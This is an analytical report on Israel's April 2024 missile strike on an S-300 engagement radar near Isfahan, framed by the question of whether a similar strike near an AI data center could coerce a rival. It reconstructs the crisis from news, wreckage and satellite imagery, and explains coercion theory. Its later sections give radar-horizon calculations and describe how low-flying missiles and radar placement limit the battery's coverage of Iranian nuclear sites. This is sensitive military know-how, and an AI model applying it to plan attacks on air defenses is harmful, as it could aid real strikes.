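# Israel's April 2024 strike on an air-defense radar at Isfahan, and whether a similar strike near an AI data center could coerce a rival

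## The April 2024 crisis and how coercion works

On 19 April 2024, Israel fired a few missiles at an air base near Isfahan, in central Iran, and damaged one engagement radar, which guides an air-defense battery's missiles to their target. The battery, a Russian-made S-300, helped protect Iran's nuclear sites, which Israel did not strike. Could a state use a similar strike near an AI data center to make a rival slow or stop an AI project?

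An AI data center is a large facility housing specialized chips that companies and governments use to train or run advanced AI models. A rival state might care about one because the models trained there could shift the military or economic balance, and because so much of an AI project's computing power is in a fixed location.

The attack at Isfahan was a demonstration strike, a small attack meant mainly to show what the attacker could do rather than to destroy what it threatens. It looks like a useful precedent because the attack was small, the threat behind it was grave, and Iran did not retaliate at the time. But it was the third attack in a sequence, and the first two explain much of why it was so small.

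### From Damascus to Isfahan

Israel and Iran had been fighting a mostly covert conflict since 1982, much of it through Iran's allies in Lebanon, Syria and elsewhere. On 1 April 2024 Israeli aircraft destroyed a consular building in the Iranian embassy compound in Damascus. The attack killed seven officers of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that runs Iran's operations abroad. Three of them were generals, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel*. Israel said the building was a military post, not a consulate.

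Israeli officials expected little response from Iran, which had let several similar attacks pass. Bergman and Kingsley (2024) report in *Israel Planned Bigger Attack on Iran, but Scaled it Back* that the officials took this as a sign that they could continue such attacks. Within a week, Iran was privately telling neighbors and foreign diplomats that this time it would hit Israel itself. Israel then prepared a defense, coordinated with the US military command for the region, and at the same time planned a large counterattack. Its intelligence services at first expected a swarm of drones and up to ten ballistic missiles, and later raised the missile estimate to 60.

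Iran fired about twice that many. Overnight on 13 and 14 April, it launched 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to The Iran Primer. This was its first direct attack on Israel from its own territory. The attack had little effect. Israel, the United States and several partners shot down about 99 percent of the weapons, by their own account. Four ballistic missiles hit the Nevatim air base in southern Israel and did minor damage, although one US official said at least nine missiles hit two bases. Shrapnel badly wounded a seven-year-old girl.

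Hossein Salami, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, said that Iran had deliberately limited the operation to bases that Israel had used for the Damascus attack. American officials rejected this in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Iran's Attacks* (2024). They said that Iran had put more than 100 ballistic missiles in the air at once, which was at the high end of what Washington had expected, and had given no warning of its targets. The number of missiles supports the American view that Iran meant to do more, since it could have made a gesture with far fewer. Still, Iran had publicly threatened to respond for more than a week, and whatever it intended by this, the defenders used the time well.

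While Israel was still assessing the results, President Biden called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. "You got a win. Take the win," he said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), adding that the United States would neither join nor support a counterattack on Iran. His advisers feared a wider exchange, meaning a series of attacks and counterattacks that grows beyond the first strike in targets, scale or countries. They were more careful in public. When a reporter asked on a White House press call the next day whether Washington wanted Israel to do nothing, an official answered that the calculation was Israel's to make. Israel's own interceptors had stopped most of the ballistic missiles, but US aircraft had shot down more than 70 drones, so Israel had needed US help the same night that Biden refused to support a counterattack.

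The British and German foreign ministers also urged Netanyahu to show restraint, and Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Qatar argued through security and diplomatic channels that Israel should carry out only a limited attack, according to a Reuters report in The Algemeiner, *Israel's Iran Attack Carefully Calibrated After Internal Splits, US Pressure* (2024).

Israel's war cabinet had much larger options. Three senior Israeli officials told Bergman and Kingsley that its members had discussed bombing several military targets across Iran, some of them near Tehran. Former officials and analysts who spoke to Reuters also listed strikes on nuclear sites and Revolutionary Guard bases, assassinations and cyberattacks as options. Two members of the war cabinet, the former military chiefs Benny Gantz and Gadi Eisenkot, wanted to respond while the barrage was still under way, but gave way after Biden's call.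 According to the same Reuters report, carried by The Japan Times (2024), the three voting members had ruled out strategic targets, including the nuclear facilities, by Monday 15 April because attacking them would almost certainly start a regional war.

The cabinet approved a strike for that Monday night and then called it off at the last minute. The officials who spoke to Bergman and Kingsley attributed the reversal to fear that Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militia in Lebanon, would step up its attacks on northern Israel. Reuters' sources instead described a divided cabinet and strong warnings from abroad. Both accounts rest on anonymous officials, some of whom had an interest in making Israel's restraint look strategic, so it is safer to rely on what the cabinet did than on the reasons officials gave.

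The success of the missile defense seems to be a well-supported cause of Israel's limited response, and it had little to do with diplomacy. A US defense official said on the White House call that successful missile defense gives leaders room to decide what to do next. If a few dozen missiles had hit Israeli towns, it is hard to believe that Israel would have settled for striking one radar.

The strike came early on Friday 19 April. Israeli aircraft fired from well west of Iranian airspace, and at least one missile hit the S-300 battery. Iran reported only three small drones and no damage, and Israel made no official comment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, confirmed that Iran's nuclear sites were undamaged. A senior Iranian official told Reuters Tehran had no plan to retaliate, as The Iran Primer's *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from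 Iran* records.

### The base and the two nuclear sites

The missiles struck the Eighth Shekari Air Base, which shares its runways with Isfahan's international airport, more than 300 km south of Tehran. The base houses Iran's American-built F-14 fighters, and an Iranian air force commander once called it the heart of the force. It was also one of the few places where Iran kept S-300 batteries. *Assessing Israel's Strike on Iran*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, names only two others, Tehran and the port of Bushehr.

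The base's location matters because it lies between two nuclear sites. About 20 km to the south is the Isfahan Nuclear Technology Center, a research complex where Iran also converted uranium into the form needed for enrichment. To the north is the Natanz enrichment complex, where centrifuges increase the concentration of the uranium isotope needed for reactors and, at higher levels, weapons. The German broadcaster DW describes Natanz as Iran's main enrichment center and notes that Iran built it in underground bunkers to protect it from air attack.

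Published figures for the distance between the base and Natanz vary widely. CSIS gives about 100 km, Iran International's *Iran's Air Defense System Hit, New Satellite Image Shows* (2024) gives 150 km, and other accounts go as high as 170 km. The base lies at about 32.75° north and 51.86° east, and Natanz at about 33.73° north and 51.73° east. This puts Natanz some 108 km north and 12 km west of the base, or about 110 km away in a straight line. The longer figures may be road distances, but they are wrong for aircraft and missiles.

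The strike signaled that a missile able to reach the radar could also have reached Natanz. The base and Natanz are at nearly the same longitude, so both are at about the same range from an aircraft firing from far to the west. But the hit was only partial evidence that Israel could destroy the centrifuges at Natanz, which, unlike the radar, were not in the open.

### The vocabulary of coercion, with examples from the crisis

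Coercion is the use of threats or limited force to change another state's decision. If Israel had destroyed the centrifuge halls at Natanz, enrichment there would have stopped whatever Iran's leaders decided. Damaging a radar does not stop enrichment, so the strike could achieve something beyond the damage itself only if Iran's leaders drew a conclusion from it and acted differently.

Coercion comes in two forms. The first, deterrence, aims to stop a rival from starting something. Iran tried it on 14 April, when Salami warned that if Israel attacked Iranian interests, property or people at any point, "it will face counterattack from within the Islamic Republic of Iran", according to the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization. Five days later Israel attacked a base on Iranian soil, and Iran did not counterattack. The threat did not prevent the attack, but it may have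 reduced its size, because fear of a forceful Iranian reply was among the reasons Israeli leaders dropped their larger plans.

Compellence aims to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. The crisis offers no clean example, but the nearest is the Damascus attack. A US official on the White House call said the officers killed there belonged to a command that organized "regular and ongoing attacks against Israel". Israel probably meant both to persuade Iran to end those attacks, which is compellence, and to stop these officers from organizing more, which is plain military force because it hardly depends on Iran's decisions.

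The distinction is easier to draw in the Isfahan case. Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz before the strike, and Israel did not publicly demand that it stop. Israel apparently wanted to prevent another barrage, so the strike was an attempt at deterrence. A state that struck near a data center to halt an AI project already under way would be attempting compellence, so Isfahan is a weaker precedent for such a strike than it first appears.

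Any coercive threat also has to answer two doubts in the rival's mind. One is whether the attacker can carry out the threat, and this is the doubt the Isfahan strike answered best. Israel hit part of a modern air-defense system without sending aircraft into Iranian airspace. International Crisis Group cited an unnamed US official as saying that the operation was meant "to send a signal to Iran that Israel has these capabilities". Iran's barrage of more than 300 weapons had roughly the opposite effect, because it left observers wondering how many would ever get through.

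The other doubt concerns resolve, whether the attacker is willing to carry out the threat and bear the consequences. On this the barrage was the more impressive of the two. Before April Israeli officials had judged from Iran's past restraint that it would put up with attacks like the one in Damascus, and they were wrong. Most of Iran's missiles failed, but Iran had fired them from its own territory at a country with a stronger air force and American help, and nobody could assume afterwards that it would not do so again. (It did, that October.)

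Israel's resolve was harder to judge. The strike implied that Israel could hit the nuclear sites next, but the war cabinet had already decided that week against doing so, and Reuters reported the decision almost as soon as the strike was over. The threat still had some force, because a cabinet that rejected the option after an Iranian barrage that did little harm might choose it later in worse circumstances. But Iran learned much more on 19 April about Israel's capabilities than about its willingness to use them.

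Assurance is the believable promise that a rival who complies will not be attacked anyway. Without it, the rival has no reason to give in, because it expects to be attacked either way. Iran offered a version of assurance during its own barrage. It sent Washington a message through Switzerland, which passes communications between the two governments, suggesting that it would be finished after this attack. The next day, its military chief of staff said publicly that the operations were over and that Iran did not intend to continue them.

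The US official who disclosed the first of those messages pointed out that it arrived while the attack was still going on. Israel had little reason to trust it then, but it became believable when Iran stopped firing. Israel made no comparable public promise after Isfahan because it did not admit to the strike. Iran had to judge whether more attacks were coming by how small this one was and by the quiet that followed.

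## What was hit at Isfahan and how outsiders found out

It is well established that a missile fired from outside Iran hit the battery's engagement radar, although neither government publicly confirmed it at the time. Journalists and analysts pieced this together within about five days from anonymous officials, wreckage in Iraq and commercial satellite images. They had less success determining how many missiles Israel fired, what type they were and where they were launched.

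Israel confirmed its role only in November 2024, when Netanyahu told parliament that Israel had destroyed one of four S-300 batteries "around Tehran" that April, according to Jewish Insider (2024). His statement does not describe the damage reliably, because Isfahan is far from Tehran and the satellite images show damage to one radar rather than to a whole battery.

### The missiles and the drones

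A senior US official gave the most specific early account, telling ABC News that Israeli fighter aircraft had fired three missiles at an air-defense radar site (Good Morning America, 2024). According to Israel National News, the same official said the first assessment, which was not yet finished, was that the strike had taken out the site.

Other reports from that day contradicted this and each other. Ynetnews' *Target of Israeli attack in Iran was a military base near Natanz* relayed both a Fox report that Israel had used no manned aircraft and a Saudi channel's report of three F-35 jets.

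Better evidence came from Iranian officials. Two of them, along with three Western officials, confirmed that Israel had used drones and at least one missile fired from a warplane, according to The New York Times' *Israeli Weapon Damaged Iranian Air Defenses Without Being Detected, Officials Say*. The two Iranians also said that the weapon had hit an S-300 system. They were contradicting their own government, which makes them more credible on this point than American or Israeli officials with a reason to publicize a success. An Iranian official quoted in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* conceded that the attack included a few missiles but said that Iran had intercepted them.

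Bergman and Kingsley report that one missile hit the battery and another exploded in midair. An Israeli official told them that the air force deliberately destroyed the second missile once it was clear that the first had hit its target, to avoid doing too much damage. A Western official said that the second missile might have malfunctioned.

The account of the deliberate destruction therefore rests on one anonymous official, whose government it makes look good, and no public evidence confirms it. An observer on the ground could hardly have distinguished among deliberate destruction, a malfunction, and the interception that the Iranian official claimed. The account is too weak to support an argument about Israeli restraint. The third missile in the American count may have hit the same radar or missed, or the count may be wrong.

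The drones were probably real, because both sides described them. Gambrell (2024), in *Iran fires air defenses after spotting drones*, reported that morning that Iran had fired at suspected drones near the air base and a nuclear site. Iran said it had shot down three. Israeli officials told Bergman and Kingsley that Israel had sent quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, to confuse the air defenses. Iran's foreign minister said the drones had taken off inside Iran and flown only a few hundred meters. That is plausible for such small machines, and it would mean that Israel had people or equipment inside the country. Videos that BBC Verify examined show a series of flashes in the sky, reportedly over Isfahan. The flashes are consistent with air-defense fire, but the videos don't show what the defenders were shooting at.

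But small drones do not explain the damage to the radar. Farzin Nadimi, a military analyst at the Washington Institute, told Iran International that "toy quadcopters" could not have caused that much damage.

Israel may also have had a second target. Iranian officials told The New York Times that Israel had tried to attack something in Tabriz, about 800 km to the northwest, where air defenses fired at a "suspicious object" the same night. *Iran Update, April 19, 2024* (Jhaveri, Tyson and colleagues, 2024) records the claim along with Iranian media reports that nothing there was damaged.

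### The wreckage in Iraq

On the day of the strike, an outlet linked to Iraqi Shia militias posted photographs of large missile parts in open country in Iraq. Some of the experts who spoke to the Financial Times thought these were most likely boosters from an Israeli Blue Sparrow missile, which are rocket sections that drop off once their fuel runs out. Early Pentagon assessments also suggested this, according to one person briefed on them.

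The Israeli company Rafael originally designed the Sparrow missiles as targets for testing Israel's missile defenses, so they imitate incoming ballistic missiles. An aircraft releases the missile, which then climbs and comes down at high speed. The family has a range of up to 2,000 km. Israel later made a version with a live warhead.

The Open Source Munitions Portal, a public catalog of weapon remains, lists wreckage at two places in Iraq: Latifiya, south of Baghdad, and Al-Aziziyah, farther southeast. OSMP (2024) tentatively assigns the pieces to the Blue Sparrow family and says they could be from a variant developed to hit ground targets. Both entries list suspension lugs, the fittings that attach a missile to an aircraft. The two towns are about 65 km apart, so the wreckage probably came from at least two missiles, which fits the officials' counts of two or three.

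Israeli media had named a different weapon, the Rampage, which is a guided artillery rocket adapted for aircraft. The War Zone's *Mystery Weapon Appears In Iraqi Field After Israeli Strike (Updated)* compared the photographs with both. The Rampage has a single long bulge where its lugs attach, while the wreckage has two separate bulges and a body that looks shorter and thicker. The Rampage is also better suited to targets near the border, and Isfahan is about 400 km from the nearest part of Iraq. The article's best guess was that the wreckage came from a variant of Rocks, an attack missile that Rafael developed from the Sparrow line, but it called this inconclusive. It also said the wreckage might be left over from a missile that Iran or its allies had fired earlier.

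That last possibility looks weaker now. Similar boosters turned up in Iraq after long-range strikes on Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, according to Army Recognition (2026). A missile from the Sparrow family, with Rocks counted as a member, is the most likely weapon, but neither government has named it. (The Associated Press described the wreckage as the remains of surface-to-air missiles, which none of these specialists did.)

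The wreckage also helps show where the launch took place, which officials and analysts disagreed about. Unnamed US officials said the aircraft were over Iraq. CSIS cites "some evidence" of a launch from Syrian airspace, and analysts who studied flight data thought tanker planes had refueled the jets there.

A booster falls between the launch point and the target. Latifiya and Al-Aziziyah both lie almost due west of Isfahan, so if the boosters came from this strike, the aircraft fired from west of Latifiya, over western Iraq or Syria. Western officials told The New York Times that neither the aircraft nor the missile had crossed Jordan, which lies on the direct route from Israel to Iraq. The obvious alternative is a route through Syria.

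Syria's defense ministry reported Israeli strikes on air-defense positions in the south of the country shortly before 3 a.m. local time, about 90 minutes before the first confirmation of an attack on Iran. Local media said one of the targets was a radar battalion. A former senior US defense official told the Financial Times that this would fit with Israel clearing a corridor for its jets. But Jhaveri and colleagues point out that Israel had bombed Syrian positions in the same province before, in response to rocket fire. The timing therefore suggests a connection but doesn't establish one. It is still unclear whether the aircraft fired from over Syria or over Iraq, but in both cases they were hundreds of kilometers from Iran's air defenses.

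### The satellite images

Commercial satellites had photographed the base before the strike, so analysts could compare images from before and after. A 15 April image from the American company Umbra shows an S-300 system, with its radar vehicles and launchers, at the northwestern corner of the base.

Umbra took its next image at 10:18 a.m. local time on 19 April, a few hours after the explosions. Its satellites use synthetic aperture radar, which sends radio waves to the ground and builds a picture from the echoes. This works at night and through cloud, and shows the shapes of vehicles and buildings in fine detail. But it does not record color, so it cannot show burn marks.

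BBC Verify compared the two images in an analysis that The Namibian reprinted. The later image showed damage and debris around one component, "probably a radar", which had shifted slightly. Other vehicles had left the site. CNN reported no large craters or destroyed buildings in Umbra imagery from the same time. This is consistent with a precise hit on a single vehicle, though some readers took it to mean that the attack had failed. The image could not establish how bad the damage was, and analysts disagreed over whether the radar was damaged or destroyed, according to The National's *New satellite images show scorched Iranian defence base after reported Israeli strike* (2024).

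An optical image from Planet Labs, another American company, was too coarse to show the vehicle clearly, but BBC Verify found a scorch mark at the same location that was absent from images taken on 11 and 15 April. Iran's state news agency, IRNA, disputed this in *Images disprove claims Iran's air defenses were damaged in suspected Israeli attacks* (2024), saying the dark patch was only the radar's shadow. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier images, because the battery was already in place on 15 April and should have cast a similar shadow then. A shadow also doesn't explain the debris in the Umbra image.

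The clearest evidence came from two Airbus satellite images taken on 19 and 20 April. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programs, published them on 23 April. According to the institute's analysis, as summarized by The Jerusalem Post (2024), the first image shows that the vehicle carrying the radar was hit and probably caught fire. Marks on the ground nearby looked like residue from firefighting fluid. Someone had then covered the radar. By the next day, a different vehicle stood in its place.

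The Associated Press published a more detailed image that Planet Labs took on Monday 22 April. *Satellite photos suggest Iran air defense radar struck in Isfahan*, the AP report carried by ABC News, describes burn marks around the radar's position. The image confirmed the fire for a much wider audience. If the Airbus images are read correctly, Iran had replaced the radar vehicle two days before, so the new image could not show the state of the one Israel had hit. This may be why IRNA could cite the same image as proof that the radar was unharmed.

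None of the images shows exactly when the rest of the battery left, but the Umbra images show that it left between 15 April and the morning of 19 April. AP reported that the other components appeared to have left before the attack. According to Ynetnews, Chris Biggers, a former US government imagery analyst who did much of the early work on these images, told The Telegraph that Iran moved them immediately after the attack in case Israel struck again. The timing matters a little because an early move would mean that Iran had expected an attack on this site and left the radar there anyway.

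### Identifying the radar

An S-300 battery has a search radar, a command vehicle, an engagement radar and up to six launchers. The launchers surround the engagement radar, so an analyst can often identify each vehicle from the layout, even in a poor image. The damage at Isfahan was where CSIS says the engagement radar usually sits, and Biggers and others had already identified the vehicle at that spot in earlier images.

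Western analysts identified it as a member of the 30N6 series, the Russian engagement radars built for the S-300. Published accounts call it either "Flap Lid" or "Tomb Stone", NATO's names for older and newer versions, and give different suffixes. Russia sold Iran the S-300PMU2, which uses the 30N6E2, a Tomb Stone. The radar's function was the same whichever version it was. IRNA, Iran's state news agency, also said that the dark patch was at the location of the 30N6E2, so it agreed with the Western analysts about which vehicle stood there and disagreed only about its condition.

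Most specialists who assessed the radar's condition concluded that Israel had destroyed it. CSIS wrote that the attack "probably destroyed only a single" engagement radar. Nadimi, who examined a separate image dated 20 April, had no doubt that the radar was destroyed, and the defense publisher Janes stated this as fact in 2026. Signs of fire on the vehicle support their conclusion. However, Nicole Grajewski, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the AP that Iran would probably need Russian help to repair the radar, which suggests that she did not consider it a total loss.

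The battery's launchers and much of its support equipment survived, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Whither the Iranian S-300?*. Netanyahu's claim to have destroyed a battery is therefore true only in the sense that losing this radar disables a battery, and only for as long as Iran had no substitute.

### The radar that appeared the next day

Iran seemed to have a replacement radar almost at once. CSIS and the Institute both saw a vehicle at the spot within a day of the strike. The Economist's *How Iran covered up the damage from Israel's strikes* (2024) describes this as swapping a destroyed radar for a new one, which suggests that Iran had repaired the battery. Biggers, whose analysis the magazine used, thought Iran had not repaired it.

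He identified the new vehicle as a 96L6E, which NATO calls "Cheese Board". This radar finds aircraft and missiles at long range and helps the battery pick its targets, but it does not guide interceptors, so a battery with a 96L6E in place of its 30N6 could not operate normally. Iran had also left the launch canisters upright, as though ready to fire, according to Israel National News. Biggers called it "a case of denial and deception to suggest the site is still operational".

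CSIS was more cautious, raising the 96L6E as a possibility but saying that commercial imagery could not show which radar Iran had installed or whether the system worked. Part of the difficulty is resolution, since analysts have to tell two truck-mounted radars apart by their outlines. The larger problem is that even a perfect photograph would show only a vehicle's shape and position, not whether the radar is transmitting, whether its data reach the command vehicle and launchers, or whether its electronics work. To learn that, an observer would have to pick up the radar's signals or watch the battery fire.

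On balance, the evidence still suggests that the replacement did not work. The Institute also thought the new vehicle was a different type from the one that burned, and if either reading is right, the battery could not have worked as designed even with every component in good order. Nobody outside Iran knows how long this lasted or whether Iran found a way around it. Arms Control Wonk cites Grajewski's report that in February 2025 Iran showed an S-300 firing with an Iranian-made radar, but says it is unknown whether the Isfahan battery could operate after the strike.

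### The nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency reported on the day of the strike that Isfahan's nuclear sites were undamaged. BBC Verify had no satellite images of them when it published its analysis two days later, so outsiders at first relied on the agency's report. But Iranian media also reported the sites unharmed, and the US official who described the strike named only the radar site as its target. Iran had fired its air defenses near one nuclear site that morning, which shows that its crews saw or feared something there but doesn't show that Israel attacked the site.

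## Why Israel's choice of a guidance radar mattered

An S-300 battery finds aircraft with one radar and guides missiles to them with another. Israel hit the guidance radar, so Iran could still watch for an air raid after the strike, but the battery at Isfahan could not shoot at the aircraft. The CSIS analysts think this choice let Israel threaten Iran's nuclear sites without making Iran fear that an attack on them had begun. The way the battery works supports their claim about the threat better than their claim about Iran's fears.

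### From search to interception

Iran has the S-300PMU2, a version that Russian engineers developed in the mid-1990s. Finding a target is the job of an early-warning radar, which covers every direction at long range. Kopp (2009), in *Almaz-Antey S-300PMU2 Favorit*, describes the standard arrangement, in which one command post and one large early-warning radar serve up to six batteries. A battery working alone can use the smaller 96L6E, which has a range of 300 km and can track 100 targets at once, according to Aviation Week. (This is the type that Biggers thought Iran had parked at Isfahan in place of the radar Israel hit.)

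An early-warning radar shows the crew roughly where an aircraft is and where it is heading. Guiding a missile requires a more precise measurement, which the battery's engagement radar provides. All radar-guided air defenses divide the work this way, as Bronk (2020) explains in *Modern Russian and Chinese Integrated Air Defence Systems*.

The command post picks a target and sends its position to the battery. The engagement radar then searches that part of the sky with a narrow beam until it finds the target and locks on. The radar steers the beam electronically, so it can switch between targets very quickly, but only within the sector its antenna faces. Valka.cz, a Czech military reference site, lists that sector as 90 degrees wide, or 60 for the oldest model. The radar can track 12 targets within the sector and guide two missiles at each of six of them.

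When the crew fires, gas pressure throws the missile straight up out of its tube before the motor ignites. From then on the missile depends on the engagement radar on the ground, which keeps its beam on the target. The missile picks up the reflected energy and relays it to the radar, whose computer calculates a correction and sends it back. Engineers call this track-via-missile guidance.

The guidance radar works only while it has a clear line to the target. The Swedish defense researcher Robert Dalsjö stressed this in an interview about the closely related S-400, Defense & Aerospace Report's *Swedish Defence Research Agency’s Dalsjö on Realities vs Hype* (2019). He said the missiles then in service needed the ground radar to illuminate the target throughout the engagement. Some newer missiles carry their own small radar, and Bronk notes that a battery can use data from elsewhere to fire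 these at targets its own radars cannot detect. The S-300PMU2's standard long-range missile does not carry its own radar.

### What Iran lost

Without the engagement radar, the early-warning radar can still find an intruder, and the crew can follow it on a screen. The launchers still hold working missiles, but nothing can guide the missiles to the intruder.

Losing an early-warning radar instead would have impaired the battery less. Kopp lists search modes among the engagement radar's functions, so a battery without an early-warning radar can still search a limited sector for targets or get their positions from a radar elsewhere. An early-warning radar cannot replace an engagement radar in the same way.

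A second S-300 battery nearby could have covered the gap, but Iran may not have had one. Russia probably delivered only four sets, according to the AP report carried by ABC News, and Iran had spread them across at least three places. Moving an engagement radar from Tehran or Bushehr would have opened a gap there.

Buying a new one was not simple either. Iran agreed to pay $800 million for the system in 2007, but Russia suspended the sale three years later because the United States and Israel objected. Deliveries did not finish until October 2016, according to CSIS's *S-300*. Iran had wanted the system to deter air strikes, including Israeli ones, so the target had a symbolic value well beyond the price of one vehicle.

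### The argument that Israel chose the target to limit the danger

In the CSIS analysis, written within days of the strike, Alexander Palmer, Daniel Byman, Seth Jones and Joseph Bermudez argue that Israel wanted to deter Iran without starting a wider exchange, and that its choice of target served both aims.

The strike was threatening because of what the battery protected. Iran keeps its S-300s permanently at its most important military and political sites, and the Isfahan battery stood between two nuclear complexes. Attacking it therefore drew attention to the complexes, although no missile landed near either.

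In their account, the strike was restrained because it avoided what might have pushed Iran to retaliate. Heavy damage or many deaths could have obliged Iran's leaders to prove to the public, and to the Revolutionary Guard veterans among the political elite, that they would hit back. Israel instead destroyed one piece of military equipment that Iran could replace. If Iran had feared that the strike was the start of a larger operation, it might also have felt pressure to fire its missiles before Israel destroyed them on the ground. But Iran still had its early-warning radars, so it could be fairly confident that "the sky above Natanz was not about to be full of Israeli jets".

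The analysts add that Israel avoided crossing a new symbolic line. Earlier attacks on Iranian military sites had probably used quadcopters, and this one looked much the same from the ground and in Iranian media reports, which mentioned only drones.

The damage was small by military standards and not the kind that brings crowds into the streets, but CSIS itself judges that Iran lost more on 19 April than Israel had lost to Iran's barrage. Calling the radar "replaceable" also slightly understates the loss, since Iran had waited nine years for the original and, in Grajewski's view, would probably need Russian help with repairs.

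To the Iranian public, the strike resembled earlier drone attacks, but the resemblance was much weaker for Iran's commanders, who had wreckage to examine. Launching a missile from an aircraft outside Iran demonstrated far more capability than launching a quadcopter from a few hundred meters away, but ordinary Iranians did not hear about the missile.

More generally, it is hard to infer Israel's intentions from the target, because the choice fits military efficiency as well as it fits the theory that Israel was trying to reassure Iran. An air force with only two or three missiles to use against an S-300 battery would aim at the engagement radar anyway, because no other single hit does as much to stop the battery from firing.

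### The nuclear threats of the week before

Iran's leaders had reason to think about their nuclear sites that week even without a subtle hint from Israel. On 16 April the International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran's nuclear facilities, citing concern about an Israeli strike, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

Two days later, on the eve of the strike, Brigadier General Ahmad Haghtalab, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard corps that protects the nuclear sites, publicly made two threats (Crisis Group, 2024). He said that if Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, Iran would attack Israel's with "advanced weapons". If Israel used the threat of such an attack to pressure Iran, he said, it was "possible and conceivable" that Iran would revise its nuclear doctrine.

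That doctrine is Iran's declared position that its nuclear program is peaceful. A general who talks of revising it is hinting that Iran might build a bomb. *Tehran could review nuclear doctrine amid Israeli threats* (2024), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, cites the Iranian news agency Tasnim for his statement that Israel's threats had already made such a review possible.

The Institute for the Study of War summarizes the statement differently, as a promise to change the doctrine if Israel struck the nuclear sites. It sees the statement as part of a coordinated effort to deter such a strike and reassure Iranians that the sites were safe. That is a sensible account of the purpose, but under the quoted wording, even the threat of an attack would be reason enough to change the doctrine. If the CSIS reading is right, Israel made such a threat about a day later.

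Iran did not carry out Haghtalab's threat. On 22 April, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that nuclear weapons "have no place in our nuclear doctrine". Perhaps Haghtalab was bluffing, or perhaps Iran's leaders preferred not to acknowledge a threat that Israel had not stated.

According to Reuters, Israel's war cabinet had decided by 15 April, three days before Haghtalab spoke, not to strike the nuclear sites, so his statement should not be credited with saving them. It is more useful as evidence that Iranian officials were already thinking about an attack on the nuclear program when news of explosions near Isfahan came in. They could therefore easily understand the threat and see that the attack might have started.

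### How much the radar protected Natanz

A US official described the target as "part of the protection of the Natanz nuclear facility", according to a report that International Crisis Group cites. Biggers also said that the battery covered Natanz, and called the strike "a powerful statement, given the system, the location, and how they use it". Natanz is about 110 km from the base, within the 200 km nominal range of the S-300PMU2's missile.

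But that range is only for targets the engagement radar can detect, and the Earth's curvature hides low aircraft at long distances. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the ground falls away beneath them. *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page from the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997), gives a rule of thumb for the greatest distance at which a radar can detect a target. In metric units it is

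d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the distance in kilometers, h₁ is the height of the antenna in meters and h₂ is the height of the target. Each square root, multiplied by 4.12, gives the distance to the horizon from that height, and the two distances add up. The constant comes from the Earth's radius, which engineers increase by a third because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest height at which the radar can detect something at a known distance:

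h₂ ≈ (d/4.12 − √h₁)²

If the antenna on its truck is about 6 m above the ground and the target is 100 km away, d/4.12 is 24.3 and √h₁ is 2.4. Squaring the difference, 21.8, gives a height of about 480 m. At 110 km the result is about 590 m. Kopp also lists two optional masts, 24 m and 40 m tall, which would lower these heights somewhat. The table gives the height below which an aircraft over Natanz would be hidden from the radar, to the nearest 10 m.

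| Height of the antenna | Natanz at 100 km | Natanz at 110 km |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m (on its truck, assumed) | 480 m | 590 m |
| 24 m (shorter mast) | 380 m | 480 m |
| 40 m (taller mast) | 320 m | 420 m |

The first row applies here, since the satellite images show a radar vehicle. Crews have a reason to leave the masts behind. Air Power Australia's *Almaz S-300P/PT/PS/PMU* (2006) warns that putting radars on masts severely reduces the battery's mobility, though it also calls the system "severely radar horizon limited" in its fully mobile form.

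These figures assume flat ground, but the Karkas mountains, which rise to nearly 3,900 m above sea level, stand between Isfahan and Natanz. A ridge 80 km from the radar and only 1,000 m higher than it would hide everything over Natanz below about 1,600 m. The radar's minimum detection altitude over Natanz was therefore probably higher than the table suggests, perhaps by a lot.

Even in perfect working order, the radar did little to protect Natanz from low-flying weapons. A cruise missile flying 50 m above flat ground would stay below the radar's horizon until it was about 40 km away, and it could hit Natanz without getting that close to the radar. Destroying the radar therefore did not weaken Iran's defense against that kind of attack.

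An aircraft at 8,000 m is above the horizon out to almost 380 km, so the missile's range, rather than the Earth's curvature, limits how far away the battery can engage it. The centrifuges at Natanz were underground, and aircraft usually drop the heavy bombs needed for buried targets from high altitude. The battery might have been useful against such a raid, but only if its radar faced the right way. Natanz is almost due north of the base, while Israeli aircraft would probably come from the west. A radar that faced due west and covered 90 degrees would not have covered Natanz until the crew turned the antenna.

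The battery gave the most protection to the Isfahan Nuclear Technology Center, which was only 20 km away. At that distance, the formula puts the lowest altitude the radar could see at about 6 m, so it could detect nearly anything flying there unless hills or buildings blocked its view. Losing the radar exposed the Isfahan center more than Natanz, although most published accounts of Israel's message focus on Natanz, the more important site.

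The strike may have worried Iran more because the battery failed to protect itself. If Israel used a missile from the Sparrow family, as the wreckage suggests, it came down steeply from a great height, so the horizon would not have hidden it from the radar. Russian engineers had improved the S-300PMU2 to stop ballistic missiles, and Kopp reports their claim that it destroyed Scud warheads in 1995 tests. At least one missile still got through. Grajewski told the AP that this showed Israel could penetrate Iran's air defenses.

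The strike was a fairly easy test, though, because the radar was at a known position that commercial satellites had photographed four days earlier. Most of the battery may already have left. Bronk points out that crews can pack up modern air-defense systems in minutes, which makes them hard to find and hit in a war. If Iran had expected a major attack, it could have kept its remaining batteries moving, so destroying them all would have been harder than the strike on a parked radar suggests.

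### Warning or preparation

If Israel had meant to bomb Natanz or the Isfahan center with manned aircraft that night, it would probably have begun by attacking the S-300, and the engagement radar would have been an obvious first target. Air Power Australia describes US plans of this kind, in which stealth fighters destroy engagement and early-warning radars. Bronk expects NATO air forces to spend the critical first phase of any war with Russia mostly on suppressing air defenses. So in the first minutes, the attack on the radar would have looked the same to Iran whether it was a warning or the beginning of a raid.

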